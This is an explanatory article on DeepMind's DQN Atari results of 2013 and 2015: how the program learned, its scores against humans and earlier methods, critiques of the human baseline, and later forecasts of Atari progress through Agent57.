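# DeepMind's DQN Atari results (2013 and 2015) as a starting point for measuring progress in deep reinforcement learning

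## Learning to play Atari games from the screen: the 2013 paper

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind, a London company, published it in 2013 and a larger version in 2015. DQN was an early success in combining deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them, without being shown correct answers. DeepMind tested DQN on a public collection of games that other researchers kept using for years, so anyone can compare a newer program with it on score, hours of practice or computation used. Studies of AI progress often do this, with DQN as an early data point or as the baseline.

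### Q-values and a single update

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat a game as a loop. At each step the program receives an image, picks a joystick action and gets a reward equal to the change in the score. Learning is difficult because a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so the program needs to estimate the total reward that will follow an action, with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 of a point now.

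The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the program can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A program that knew the true Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to those of the next step:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the resulting situation, and a′ is any action available there. 𝔼 is the average over any randomness. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it.

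Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure. The program starts with guesses and corrects one of them after every move. Suppose that in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the current guess for "move left" is 4.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. In the new situation the guesses are 5.0 for left, 3.0 for right and 4.5 for staying put. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5, so the old guess was 1.5 too low. The program corrects a fraction of that error, say a tenth, which raises the guess to 4.15. The 5.0 in the target is itself a guess, and only the reward adds new information. The guesses still converge to the true Q-values under mild assumptions, as *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) explains, provided that the numbers of situations and actions are finite and the program keeps trying every action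 in every situation.

That guarantee applies to a table with a separate entry for each pair, and no table could hold every possible Atari screen. The usual solution is a formula with adjustable weights that returns estimates for any situation, including those not seen before. Training then means changing the weights to reduce the squared gap between estimate and target (1.5² = 2.25 in the example). But changing the weights to correct one estimate also shifts others, sometimes making them worse.

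### What researchers believed before 2013

In 2013, the best-known success of reinforcement learning was still TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM had developed about twenty years earlier. It used a neural network to estimate the outcome of a game from the position on the board, and it learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw position, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. The versions that played world-class opponents also had hand-made inputs for expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade, and, from version 2.0, a short search ahead. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Mnih and colleagues call TD-Gammon's level of play superhuman. In Tesauro's match results, it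 was about level with the best human players, although one of the top-ranked players thought its positional judgement far better than his own.

Attempts at other games were less successful. Thrun, in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, gave his program hand-designed board features and a database of 120,000 expert games, and it won about 13% of its games against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched equally far ahead. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, first applied Tesauro's design almost unchanged to a small Go board, and it took 659,000 games to narrowly surpass a weak free program. Their second network, built around the symmetries of the Go board and trained against other programs, did far better, beating a commercial program at a low playing level within 3,000 games. Mnih and colleagues also list checkers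 among the less successful attempts, and Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver wrote of a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated the backgammon result in Othello, Go or chess.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they push the learner into a wide range of positions, help bring even random games to an end, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair trained a network without reinforcement learning. They added random noise to its weights and shifted the weights towards the altered version whenever it won. Their best players won about 45% of games against a strong public program, and Pollack and Blair credited TD-Gammon's success mainly to self-play and to backgammon itself. They did not claim to match TD-Gammon, so the experiment leaves open how much TD-Gammon's learning method added at the top level.

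There was also a theoretical worry that the learned estimates might never settle. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied methods that correct each prediction using the next one, a family that includes Q-learning. They proved that the estimates converge when the formula is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features, and the training examples come in the order in which the system visits its situations. If examples are drawn in other proportions, the weights can diverge, growing without settling. They also constructed a nonlinear formula that diverged, but called it "a warning rather than a ban", since the example was contrived and they did not know whether neural networks would behave the same way. According to Mnih and colleagues, most of the field then concentrated on linear methods. Plaat (2020), in *Learning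 to Play*, recalls a wide belief among games researchers that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, which the theses of many students who tried them anyway had confirmed.

Some researchers kept using neural networks anyway. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, had tested experience replay, the reuse of stored past moves for training, as a way to speed up learning. Riedmiller, who later worked on DQN, built neural fitted Q-learning on the same principle. His program kept every move it had made and retrained the network on the whole collection each time, so that a correction in one place would not undo what the network had learned elsewhere. On a simulated pole-balancing task, about two minutes of random attempts were enough for success in all 50 repetitions. But the network was small, with two hidden layers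 of five units and only two numbers describing the pole as input. Each retraining also took more computation as the collection grew, so the method was poorly suited to millions of screen images.

The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). They built it on an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The ALE gives a program the screen (160 by 210 pixels, 128 colours, 60 frames per second), accepts any of 18 joystick actions and reads the score. It appealed as a test because the games were varied and outsiders had designed them for people, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit a method. By 2017, when *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* appeared, the suite had inspired a dedicated academic workshop.

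Bellemare and colleagues also supplied the first scores to beat, using the linear approach. One of their feature sets divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded whether each of the 128 colours appeared in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. A linear learner using features of this kind beat trivial strategies, such as random play or repeating one action throughout, in 40 of 55 games.

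### How the 2013 program worked

DQN replaced the hand-made features with a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters across an image and learns for itself what the filters should detect. DeepMind trained a fresh network for each game, always with the same design. The program chose a new action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames in between. Each time, it went through these steps:

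1. It turned the screen grey, shrank it, and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square around the playing area. The network's input was a stack of the last four such images, since a single still picture cannot show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network computed the Q-values. Its first layer had 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels and its second had 32 filters of 4 × 4. A third layer of 256 units combined their results, and the output layer gave one number for each action valid in the game, between 4 and 18 of them. Some earlier designs took the action as an input and had to run the network once per action. DQN got all the Q-values in one pass.
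3. With probability ε the program acted at random, to explore. Otherwise it took the action with the highest Q-value. ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there.
4. It stored the move (images before, action, reward, images after) in a replay memory that held the most recent million frames.
5. It drew 32 stored moves at random, computed the target r + γ max Q for each, or just r where the game had ended, and nudged the weights to reduce the squared errors.

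During training, DeepMind clipped the rewards so that any gain in score counted as +1 and any loss as −1. Scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, and clipping let DeepMind use the same learning rate for all of them. It also meant that the program received the same reward for a large gain as for a small one. The 2015 version added a target network, a copy of the network that was updated only at intervals to provide steadier training targets.

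DQN trained for 10 million frames per game. Mnih and colleagues do not say whether this includes the frames that the program skipped. DQN had about 46 hours of play at normal speed if it does, and about 185 hours if it counts only the frames on which the program acted. Anyone who uses the 2013 program as a baseline for learning speed first needs to resolve this fourfold difference.

Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for experience replay. First, each stored move can contribute to many weight updates, so the program learns more from the same amount of play. Second, consecutive frames look much alike, and drawing moves at random from memory breaks up these correlations and makes the updates less erratic. Third, when a program learns only from its latest moves, its current behaviour determines its training data. If the best action at the moment is "left", the examples soon come mostly from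 the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference then flips, so do the examples. This feedback loop can cause the weights to get stuck or diverge. A memory that spans many past versions of the program's behaviour smooths out these shifts in the data.

Replay also determined the choice of Q-learning, because the stored moves come from older versions of the network, and Q-learning can learn about the best strategy from moves made by another strategy. DQN met neither of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's conditions, because its network was nonlinear and it drew examples out of order. Mnih and colleagues concede that they had no guarantee of convergence, but they report that no run diverged and that the network's average predicted Q-value rose smoothly while the actual scores fluctuated. The smooth curve is weaker evidence than the absence of divergence, since the predictions come from the network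 being tested. They also published no run without replay for comparison, so the 2013 paper has no measurements to support its three reasons for using replay.

### Scores on seven games

The main results are average scores per game. "Sarsa" is Bellemare and colleagues' linear learner with its best feature set, and "Contingency" is a refinement that also learned which parts of the screen the player controls.

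| Game | Random play | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

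DQN beat both linear methods on every game, usually by a factor of two or more, even though the linear methods used colour information and software that removed the background. The settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders, where the program acted on every third frame because the blinking lasers were invisible to it at every fourth. Mnih and colleagues give a single average per game, with no spread across repeated trainings, whereas Bellemare and colleagues had averaged 30 separate trials.

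DQN outscored the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call its Beam Rider result "close to human performance", a generous description because DQN reached only 55% of the expert's score. It reached 16% on Space Invaders, 10% on Q\*bert and 6% on Seaquest, which Mnih and colleagues attribute to these games needing strategies that extend over long stretches of time.

These percentages depend heavily on who held the joystick. The expert's score is the median after about two hours' play of each game. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner who had never touched an Atari 2600 and who averaged 156 points on Seaquest. DQN's 1,705 is eleven times the beginner's score and a sixteenth of the expert's. (The human-normalized scores of the 2015 paper, with random play at 0% and DeepMind's own tester at 100%, inherit this dependence.)

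The paper's abstract reports that DQN beat other programs on "six of the games", while the results section reports "all seven games". Both counts are right, because the seven is based on the average scores above and the six also includes a comparison with HyperNEAT, which evolves a network for each game by selection over many generations. HyperNEAT played without any randomness and could replay one lucky sequence of moves exactly, so Mnih and colleagues compared best single episodes. One version of HyperNEAT had a hand-made detector for the objects on the screen, and the other had a simplified colour map.

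| Game | HyperNEAT, object detector | HyperNEAT, colour map | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,616 | 1,332 | 5,184 |
| Breakout | 52 | 4 | 225 |
| Enduro | 106 | 91 | 661 |
| Pong | 19 | −16 | 21 |
| Q\*bert | 1,800 | 1,325 | 4,500 |
| Seaquest | 920 | 800 | 1,740 |
| Space Invaders | 1,720 | 1,145 | 1,075 |

Space Invaders was the only game where HyperNEAT beat DQN's best episode, and both versions of HyperNEAT did so. On the other six games, even DQN's average score was higher than HyperNEAT's best. DQN made 5% of its moves at random in the episodes behind that average, so it cannot have relied on one memorised sequence.

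The abstract's phrase "all previous approaches" should be read as covering only programs that had to learn. Bellemare and colleagues had also tested a search program that tried out moves on saved copies of the game before choosing one. It scored 5,132 on Seaquest, three times DQN's average, but it needed the emulator as a perfect model of the future and took around 15 seconds to choose each action.

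## The 2015 Nature paper and what it meant by human-level

Nature published DeepMind's second DQN paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, in February 2015. Google had bought DeepMind about a year earlier, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, an unsigned summary of the paper. The program still combined Q-learning, experience replay and a convolutional network, but DeepMind enlarged the network, trained it for far longer, added the target network and tested it all on 49 games instead of seven.

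### What changed from 2013

The new network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units. Going by the layer sizes, it had about 1.7 million adjustable weights, two and a half times as many as the 2013 network. Each input image now merged two adjacent frames, so that objects the Atari draws only on alternate frames stayed visible.

DeepMind chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and applied them unchanged to the other 44. It still trained a separate network for each game, as Google DeepMind (2016) later repeated.

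DQN trained for 50 million frames per game, counting only the frames on which it chose an action. Each action lasted four emulator frames, so the full count is 200 million. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) converts this to about 924 hours of play, or 38 days. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) puts the total for all 49 games at 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of play. Training on each game was either five or twenty times as long as in 2013, depending on whether the earlier paper's 10 million frames include the skipped ones.

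The target network deals with a problem in how DQN learns. The program trains towards targets that it computes from its own estimates, and in 2013 it computed them with weights at most one update old. The 2015 version has two sets of weights. The main network, with weights θ, chooses actions and learns. The target network, with weights θ⁻, only supplies values for the targets. Training reduces this loss:

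$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2\right]$$

The average is over moves drawn at random from the replay memory. The program copies θ into θ⁻ at intervals and keeps θ⁻ fixed in between. CleanRL, an open-source collection of reinforcement learning programs, gives the interval as 10,000 steps.

The Breakout example also shows why a moving target causes trouble. The guess for "move left" is 4.0, the best guess on the next screen is 5.0, and the target is 5.5. Successive screens look much alike, so a weight change that raises the first guess usually raises the second as well. Suppose it raises the second by 1.2 times as much. Raising the first guess by 0.15, to 4.15, then raises the second to 5.18 and the target to 5.662, so the gap between the first guess and the target grows from 1.5 to 1.512. If this keeps happening, both numbers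 rise without limit. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 5.5 for thousands of updates and the network can close the gap, although the target still jumps at each new copy.

### What replay and the target network contributed

For the Nature paper, DeepMind supplied the measurements missing in 2013 by training DQN on five games with replay on or off and the target network on or off. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the scores:

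| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

On Breakout, replay multiplied the score by about 80, and adding the target network raised it by another third. Seaquest is the exception: the target network alone did better than replay alone, and adding it to replay more than tripled the score. These runs lasted only 10 million frames, a fifth of the full training. DeepMind also tried three learning rates and reported the best average score from any evaluation during training, so the absolute numbers are somewhat inflated. This procedure is less likely to explain the large differences between columns, since it was the same for every column.

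DQN had another fault that the target network did not fix. Each target uses the highest of several estimates, and the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. If 18 actions are all worth the same and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.9 too high on average. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, trained DQN six times on each of six games and compared its predictions with the rewards it went on to collect. The predictions ended up consistently too high, and in the two worst games the scores dropped as the overestimation began. So the smooth rise in predicted Q-values, which the 2013 paper had offered as a sign of stable learning, can occur while a program is getting worse. Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the best next action with the main network and takes its value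 from the target network.

### Scores as a percentage of a human's

DQN outscored earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, as Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper, reported. For the comparison with people, DeepMind rescaled each game's score:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

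The human score came from a professional games tester. DQN scored above 75% on 29 games. Its scores ranged from 2,539% on Video Pinball and 1,708% on Boxing down to 26% on Seaquest, 2.5% on Private Eye and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. On Breakout it averaged 401 points against the tester's 32, having learned to tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it.

For the 2013 Breakout scores, the formula gives (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2), or about 560%.

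| Game | DQN's 2013 score, human-normalized |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 560% |
| Pong | 232% |
| Enduro | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 10% |
| Seaquest | 6% |

The mean of these is about 143% and the median is 53%. DQN was therefore well ahead of the human expert by the mean, but only about halfway from random play to the expert by the median. Breakout accounts for most of the difference, since the mean of the other six games is 73%. A single game can raise the mean this much because the scale has no upper limit, and the denominator is small when the human score is only slightly above random play.

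DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the Nature paper's 49 games, so its median must be above 75%. That figure depends on where the test episodes begin. DeepMind started each one from the normal opening of the game, after a short random wait. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also reports tests that start from positions taken from human play. In these tests, DQN's score fell from 43% to 7% on Alien and from 70% to just below random play on Asterix, but rose from 246% to 685% on Assault. Van Hasselt and colleagues give DQN a median of 47.5% and a mean of 122% over all 49 games from such starts.

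Memorised sequences of moves cannot fully explain the lower scores. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* had the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one, and this did little harm to DQN's performance. It seems more likely that the human starts put DQN in situations it had rarely reached in its own play.

### How good was the human?

The 75% threshold was DeepMind's own choice, and later descriptions often omit it. Lake and colleagues, who criticize the comparison, write that DQN reached human-level performance "or above" on 29 games. One of the 29 is Ice Hockey, where DQN scored 79%.

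According to the test conditions Grace (2020) quotes in *Atari early*, the tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes, and DeepMind used the average. Player and program had the same emulator, running at 60 frames per second with the sound off, and the tester could not pause, save or reload. The best defence of the comparison is that neither could hear or rewind the game. DQN had some handicaps, because it saw small grey images and made 5% of its test moves at random. It had a small advantage in training, where DeepMind ended an episode whenever the program lost a life. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, object that this gives the program game-specific help in learning to avoid death.

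Although the conditions were equal, the tester may not have been a strong player. Grace doubted that the tester was top-level, because the practice was short and a quick online search turned up higher scores. Toromanoff and colleagues, who call the usual human baseline a beginner's, collected the world records for 58 games. On DeepMind's scale, the records have a mean of 99,300% and a median of 4,400%, so in a typical game the record is 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score.

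They also rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0% and the world record as 100%. Rainbow, a later program that combines DQN with six improvements, had a median score of about 200% on the usual scale and 4.2% on the new one. Under stricter test rules and a five-minute limit, Rainbow's median on the new scale was 2.35%, and DQN's was about 1.8 percentage points lower, at roughly 0.5%.

World records are a harsh standard because they are the best results anyone has submitted and often took several hours of play. But the time limit explains little of Rainbow's shortfall, since its median rose only to 2.83% without one. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the training method. In Bowling, for example, a perfect game gives all 300 points at once, and reward clipping reduces them to 1. The program therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

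"Human-level" in the Nature paper means roughly the level of a competent player after an evening of practice with the game. Reaching that level was still a large advance on earlier programs.

### Frostbite and the speed of learning

Lake and colleagues accepted the scores but objected that DQN had nearly 500 times as much practice on each game as the tester, not counting replay, which used each frame about eight more times. Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and then has to reach it before time runs out. DQN averaged 328 points, according to the Nature paper as quoted in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), while the tester scored 4,335. DQN's score was about 6% on the human-normalized scale.

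Later variants of DQN reached 83% and 96% on Frostbite, but they needed hundreds of hours of practice. Lake and colleagues read the first variant's earlier scores from its learning curve: 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours, and under 3.5% after two hours, which is how long the tester practiced. Random play gets about 1.5%.

Two of the authors then tried the game themselves, after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. The other went from 4,060 to 6,710 in at most twenty minutes. These are single games by two people, so the numbers are rough. They also raise doubts about DeepMind's baseline, because they suggest that an academic can reach a professional tester's Frostbite average in fifteen minutes.

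One reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper said that people and DQN are not doing the same task, because a person has years of experience with objects, goals and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: people never learn from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person should not have to either. Kumaran and Hassabis had described the starting point similarly, noting that a new Breakout player already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The two sides mostly disagree about what to measure. The Nature paper compares the final performance of people and DQN, and its scores are very weak evidence of how efficiently either one learns.

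There is some evidence that knowledge of objects is part of what DQN lacked. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave Rainbow hand-made information about the objects on the screen, and its Frostbite score rose substantially.

Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colours or the goal of a game would ruin DQN's play unless it was retrained. A person told to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, can do so straight away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained Atari programs on altered games. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, three kinds of program scored 31 to 33 points on the normal game. When all the cars stood still, which makes the game easier for a person, they scored 7, 0 and 0. Painting the cars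 black had less effect, with scores of 25, 23 and 33, so the prediction about colours was too strong for this game.

### Why DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms, collecting keys and treasure. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. The first reward is a key in the first room, and walking off a platform or touching the skull on the way to it is fatal. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) breaks the route to the key into instructions, and a player who has followed the first seven still has no points.

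DQN finds new rewards only by making random moves, which works badly when many moves in a row have to be right. If each move has an even chance of being right, ten in a row succeed about once in a thousand tries and twenty in a row about once in a million. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) puts the rate for this game at one reward in about half a million random steps. DQN plays mostly at random only during its first million frames, so if steps and frames both count actions, it could expect to find the key that gives this reward once or twice in that time at best.

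Finding the key once by luck would hardly have helped. DQN trains on each stored move about eight times, so the move that reached the key would supply about eight of the eight million corrections made before the memory overwrote it. Each correction also passes value back by only one move, and reaching the key takes a long series of moves. The reward is zero everywhere else in the room, so the estimates give the program almost no reason to prefer one action to another. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) points out that people do not explore at random. A human player can see a key and a skull and guess what each is for.

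DQN can succeed at a game even when rewards are rare. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore, and puts Freeway in the same hard, sparse-reward group as Montezuma's Revenge. DQN scored 102% on Freeway, where a player can get across by repeatedly pushing the joystick up. Frostbite is also classed as hard to explore, but it gives points for each new ice floe, so DQN had rewards to learn from.

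Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the Associated Press (2015) that DQN had trouble with Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man because they involve more planning ahead. For Montezuma's Revenge, the more basic problem seems to be finding any reward at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning could master the task when researchers started a program's attempts from chosen points in a single recorded human game, so that it no longer had to find the whole route by chance.

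## Forecasts of Atari scores and how they turned out, 2016 to 2023

After 2015, researchers kept publishing programs with higher Atari scores. Most used DeepMind's human-normalized scale, so anyone could extrapolate the scores and check the forecast later. Miles Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) graded a set of AI predictions, several of which he had made by extrapolating Atari scores. In 2016, other researchers surveyed several hundred machine-learning experts, 39 of whom answered a question about the same games.

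### Straight and exponential lines

In April 2016 Brundage, who works on AI policy, plotted the best median and the best mean score that any single program had reached across the games. He extended each series with a straight line, which adds the same number of points every year, and with an exponential curve, which multiplies the score by the same factor every year. If the best median rose from 80% to 130% in a year, the straight line would give 180% after one more year and 230% after two, while the exponential would give 211% and 343%.

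The early points in such a series differed widely in score, though they were close together in time. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that DQN's median score on 49 games rose from 48% to 106% when the program replayed its most surprising moves more often. The same change raised Double DQN's median score on 57 games from 111% to 128%.

In May 2016, Brundage forecast that the best median score by the end of the year would be 190–250% in tests starting from the normal opening of each game. In January 2017, he judged this about right because two new DeepMind papers had scores near the bottom and top of that range. But his later review put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if it included a program tuned separately for each game. He excluded tuned programs when he graded his 2017 forecasts, and by that rule the 2016 forecast was too high.

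The tuned program was DeepMind's UNREAL. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists its score as 250% from positions taken from human play and 331% from the normal opening. Under the test conditions Brundage had named, UNREAL scored well above his forecast range.

### The forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Brundage published new forecasts, this time with probabilities, and five of them were about Atari. The last column gives each forecast's squared error. A Brier score is the average of these errors.

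| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| A3C's score with 5% of its data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

A program called Ape-X settled the two median forecasts with a score of 434%. Horgan and colleagues built it from DQN and several known improvements, and mainly changed how it gathered experience. For each game, 360 copies of the program played at once, each with a different rate of random moves, and sent the resulting data to a shared replay memory. A single learner trained on the moves with the largest errors and regularly sent new weights back to the copies. Ape-X took five days per game, half as long as Rainbow, but used 22.8 billion frames,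 compared with 200 million for DQN and Rainbow.

Brundage had asked Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Arcade Learning Environment, to help with the grading. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results but warned that comparing it with earlier programs was partly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He thought the median and mean forecasts had failed at equal compute. The best median score achieved with resources like those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223%, far below the forecast 300%. Brundage's forecast had no condition about compute, so he could fairly mark it true, but it would have misled a reader who took it as a prediction about better learning methods.

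The forecast about learning speed required a program to match A3C, a DeepMind method from 2016, with a twentieth of the data. It was also hard to grade, because A3C's frame count was missing from the paper where Bellemare looked for it. He first assumed 320 million frames, which meant that Rainbow had needed 7–8% of the data and narrowly missed the 5% threshold. He then compared a learning curve in the UNREAL paper with the mean score that A3C's developers had reported, and revised the figure to about a billion frames, which meant that the forecast had come true.

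Brundage's clear failure was his forecast for Montezuma's Revenge. He knew of scores near the tester's level and expected a program to pass 120% of that level within the year. One run of a 2016 program had already done so, but its developers could not reliably reproduce the result when they retrained it, and no program did better in 2017. Brundage blamed the mistake on relying on a few experts who were optimistic about progress.

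Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22 over 12 forecasts, which also covered subjects such as speech recognition, Go and StarCraft. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. His formula includes a conditional forecast about transfer learning, which he said he had left out. Without it, the score over the remaining 11 forecasts is 0.21. If the three forecasts of median and mean Atari scores count as false, as they would at equal compute, the 11-forecast score rises to 0.30, worse than always answering 50%.

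Whenever Brundage was wrong, he had overestimated progress. He pointed out that some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they could not have been too low. He also concluded that he did better by extending trends than by relying on experts or on how fashionable a topic was. His numbers support this, since the three trend forecasts average 0.12 and the other eight average 0.25. But three forecasts are a small sample, especially since they all concern the same set of games and one is nested inside another.

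### What machine-learning researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, while Brundage was making his forecasts. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw only a few of the survey's 32 specific tasks.

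One task in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) was to beat professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The question included Frostbite as an example of a game that had been difficult for DQN. Respondents estimated when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Extra computing power therefore did not count against a result, unlike in Bellemare's comparison.

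Half the respondents to the Atari question were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%, or 2021, 2026 and 2031. The other half were asked for probabilities at fixed dates, and their medians were 50% within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 92.5% within 50. Both groups put the chance at 50% by 2026, but the first reached 90% after 15 years while the second was at only 60% after 20. Grace later reported that just 19 and 20 of the survey's 352 respondents had answered the two versions, so the 10% for 2021 is the median of about 19 answers.

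### Agent57 and the human baseline

DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that the program scored above the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. The best earlier programs had managed 51 or 52. They often scored very highly on most games but learned almost nothing on the rest, because rewards were hard to find or came long after the moves that earned them.

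Agent57 deals with missing rewards by paying the program for novelty. It trains on a combined reward:

$$r_j = r^{e} + \beta_j\, r^{i}$$

Here $r^{e}$ is the reward from the game and $r^{i}$ is a bonus for reaching screens unlike those seen before. The bonus shrinks quickly as a screen becomes familiar within one game, and slowly over the whole of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent therefore earns a bonus for reaching a new part of the room even when the score stays at zero. The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. DeepMind used separate networks to estimate the two kinds of future reward so that a large bonus would not obscure the reward from the game.

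The program needs a discount factor (γ) very close to 1 to learn from long-delayed rewards. In Skiing, the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, but with γ = 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its value. A factor that high made training unstable on other games. Agent57 therefore learns 32 strategies at once, each with its own β and γ, and a selection procedure favours those that have recently scored well in the current game. On some games, it used novelty-seeking strategies early in training and points-seeking ones later.

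Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It took longer on Montezuma's Revenge, and on Skiing it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. The reported scores are somewhat flattering, because DeepMind averaged six training runs and took the highest point the average reached. Agent57 also depended on long training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives Agent57's score on Alien as 3,094 after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. The same paper introduces a successor, MEME, which reached 41,049 on that game with 200 million frames, the amount DQN had used.

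These results also allow a longer test of Brundage's lines. The median doubled about every 14 months between DQN's 79% in February 2015 and Ape-X's 434% at the end of 2017, both measured from the normal opening. Extending that exponential to March 2020 gives about 1,700%, while a straight line gives about 720%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report medians of 1,933% for Agent57 and 2,382% for MuZero, another DeepMind program. The exponential came closer to both, but the later scores took far more training.

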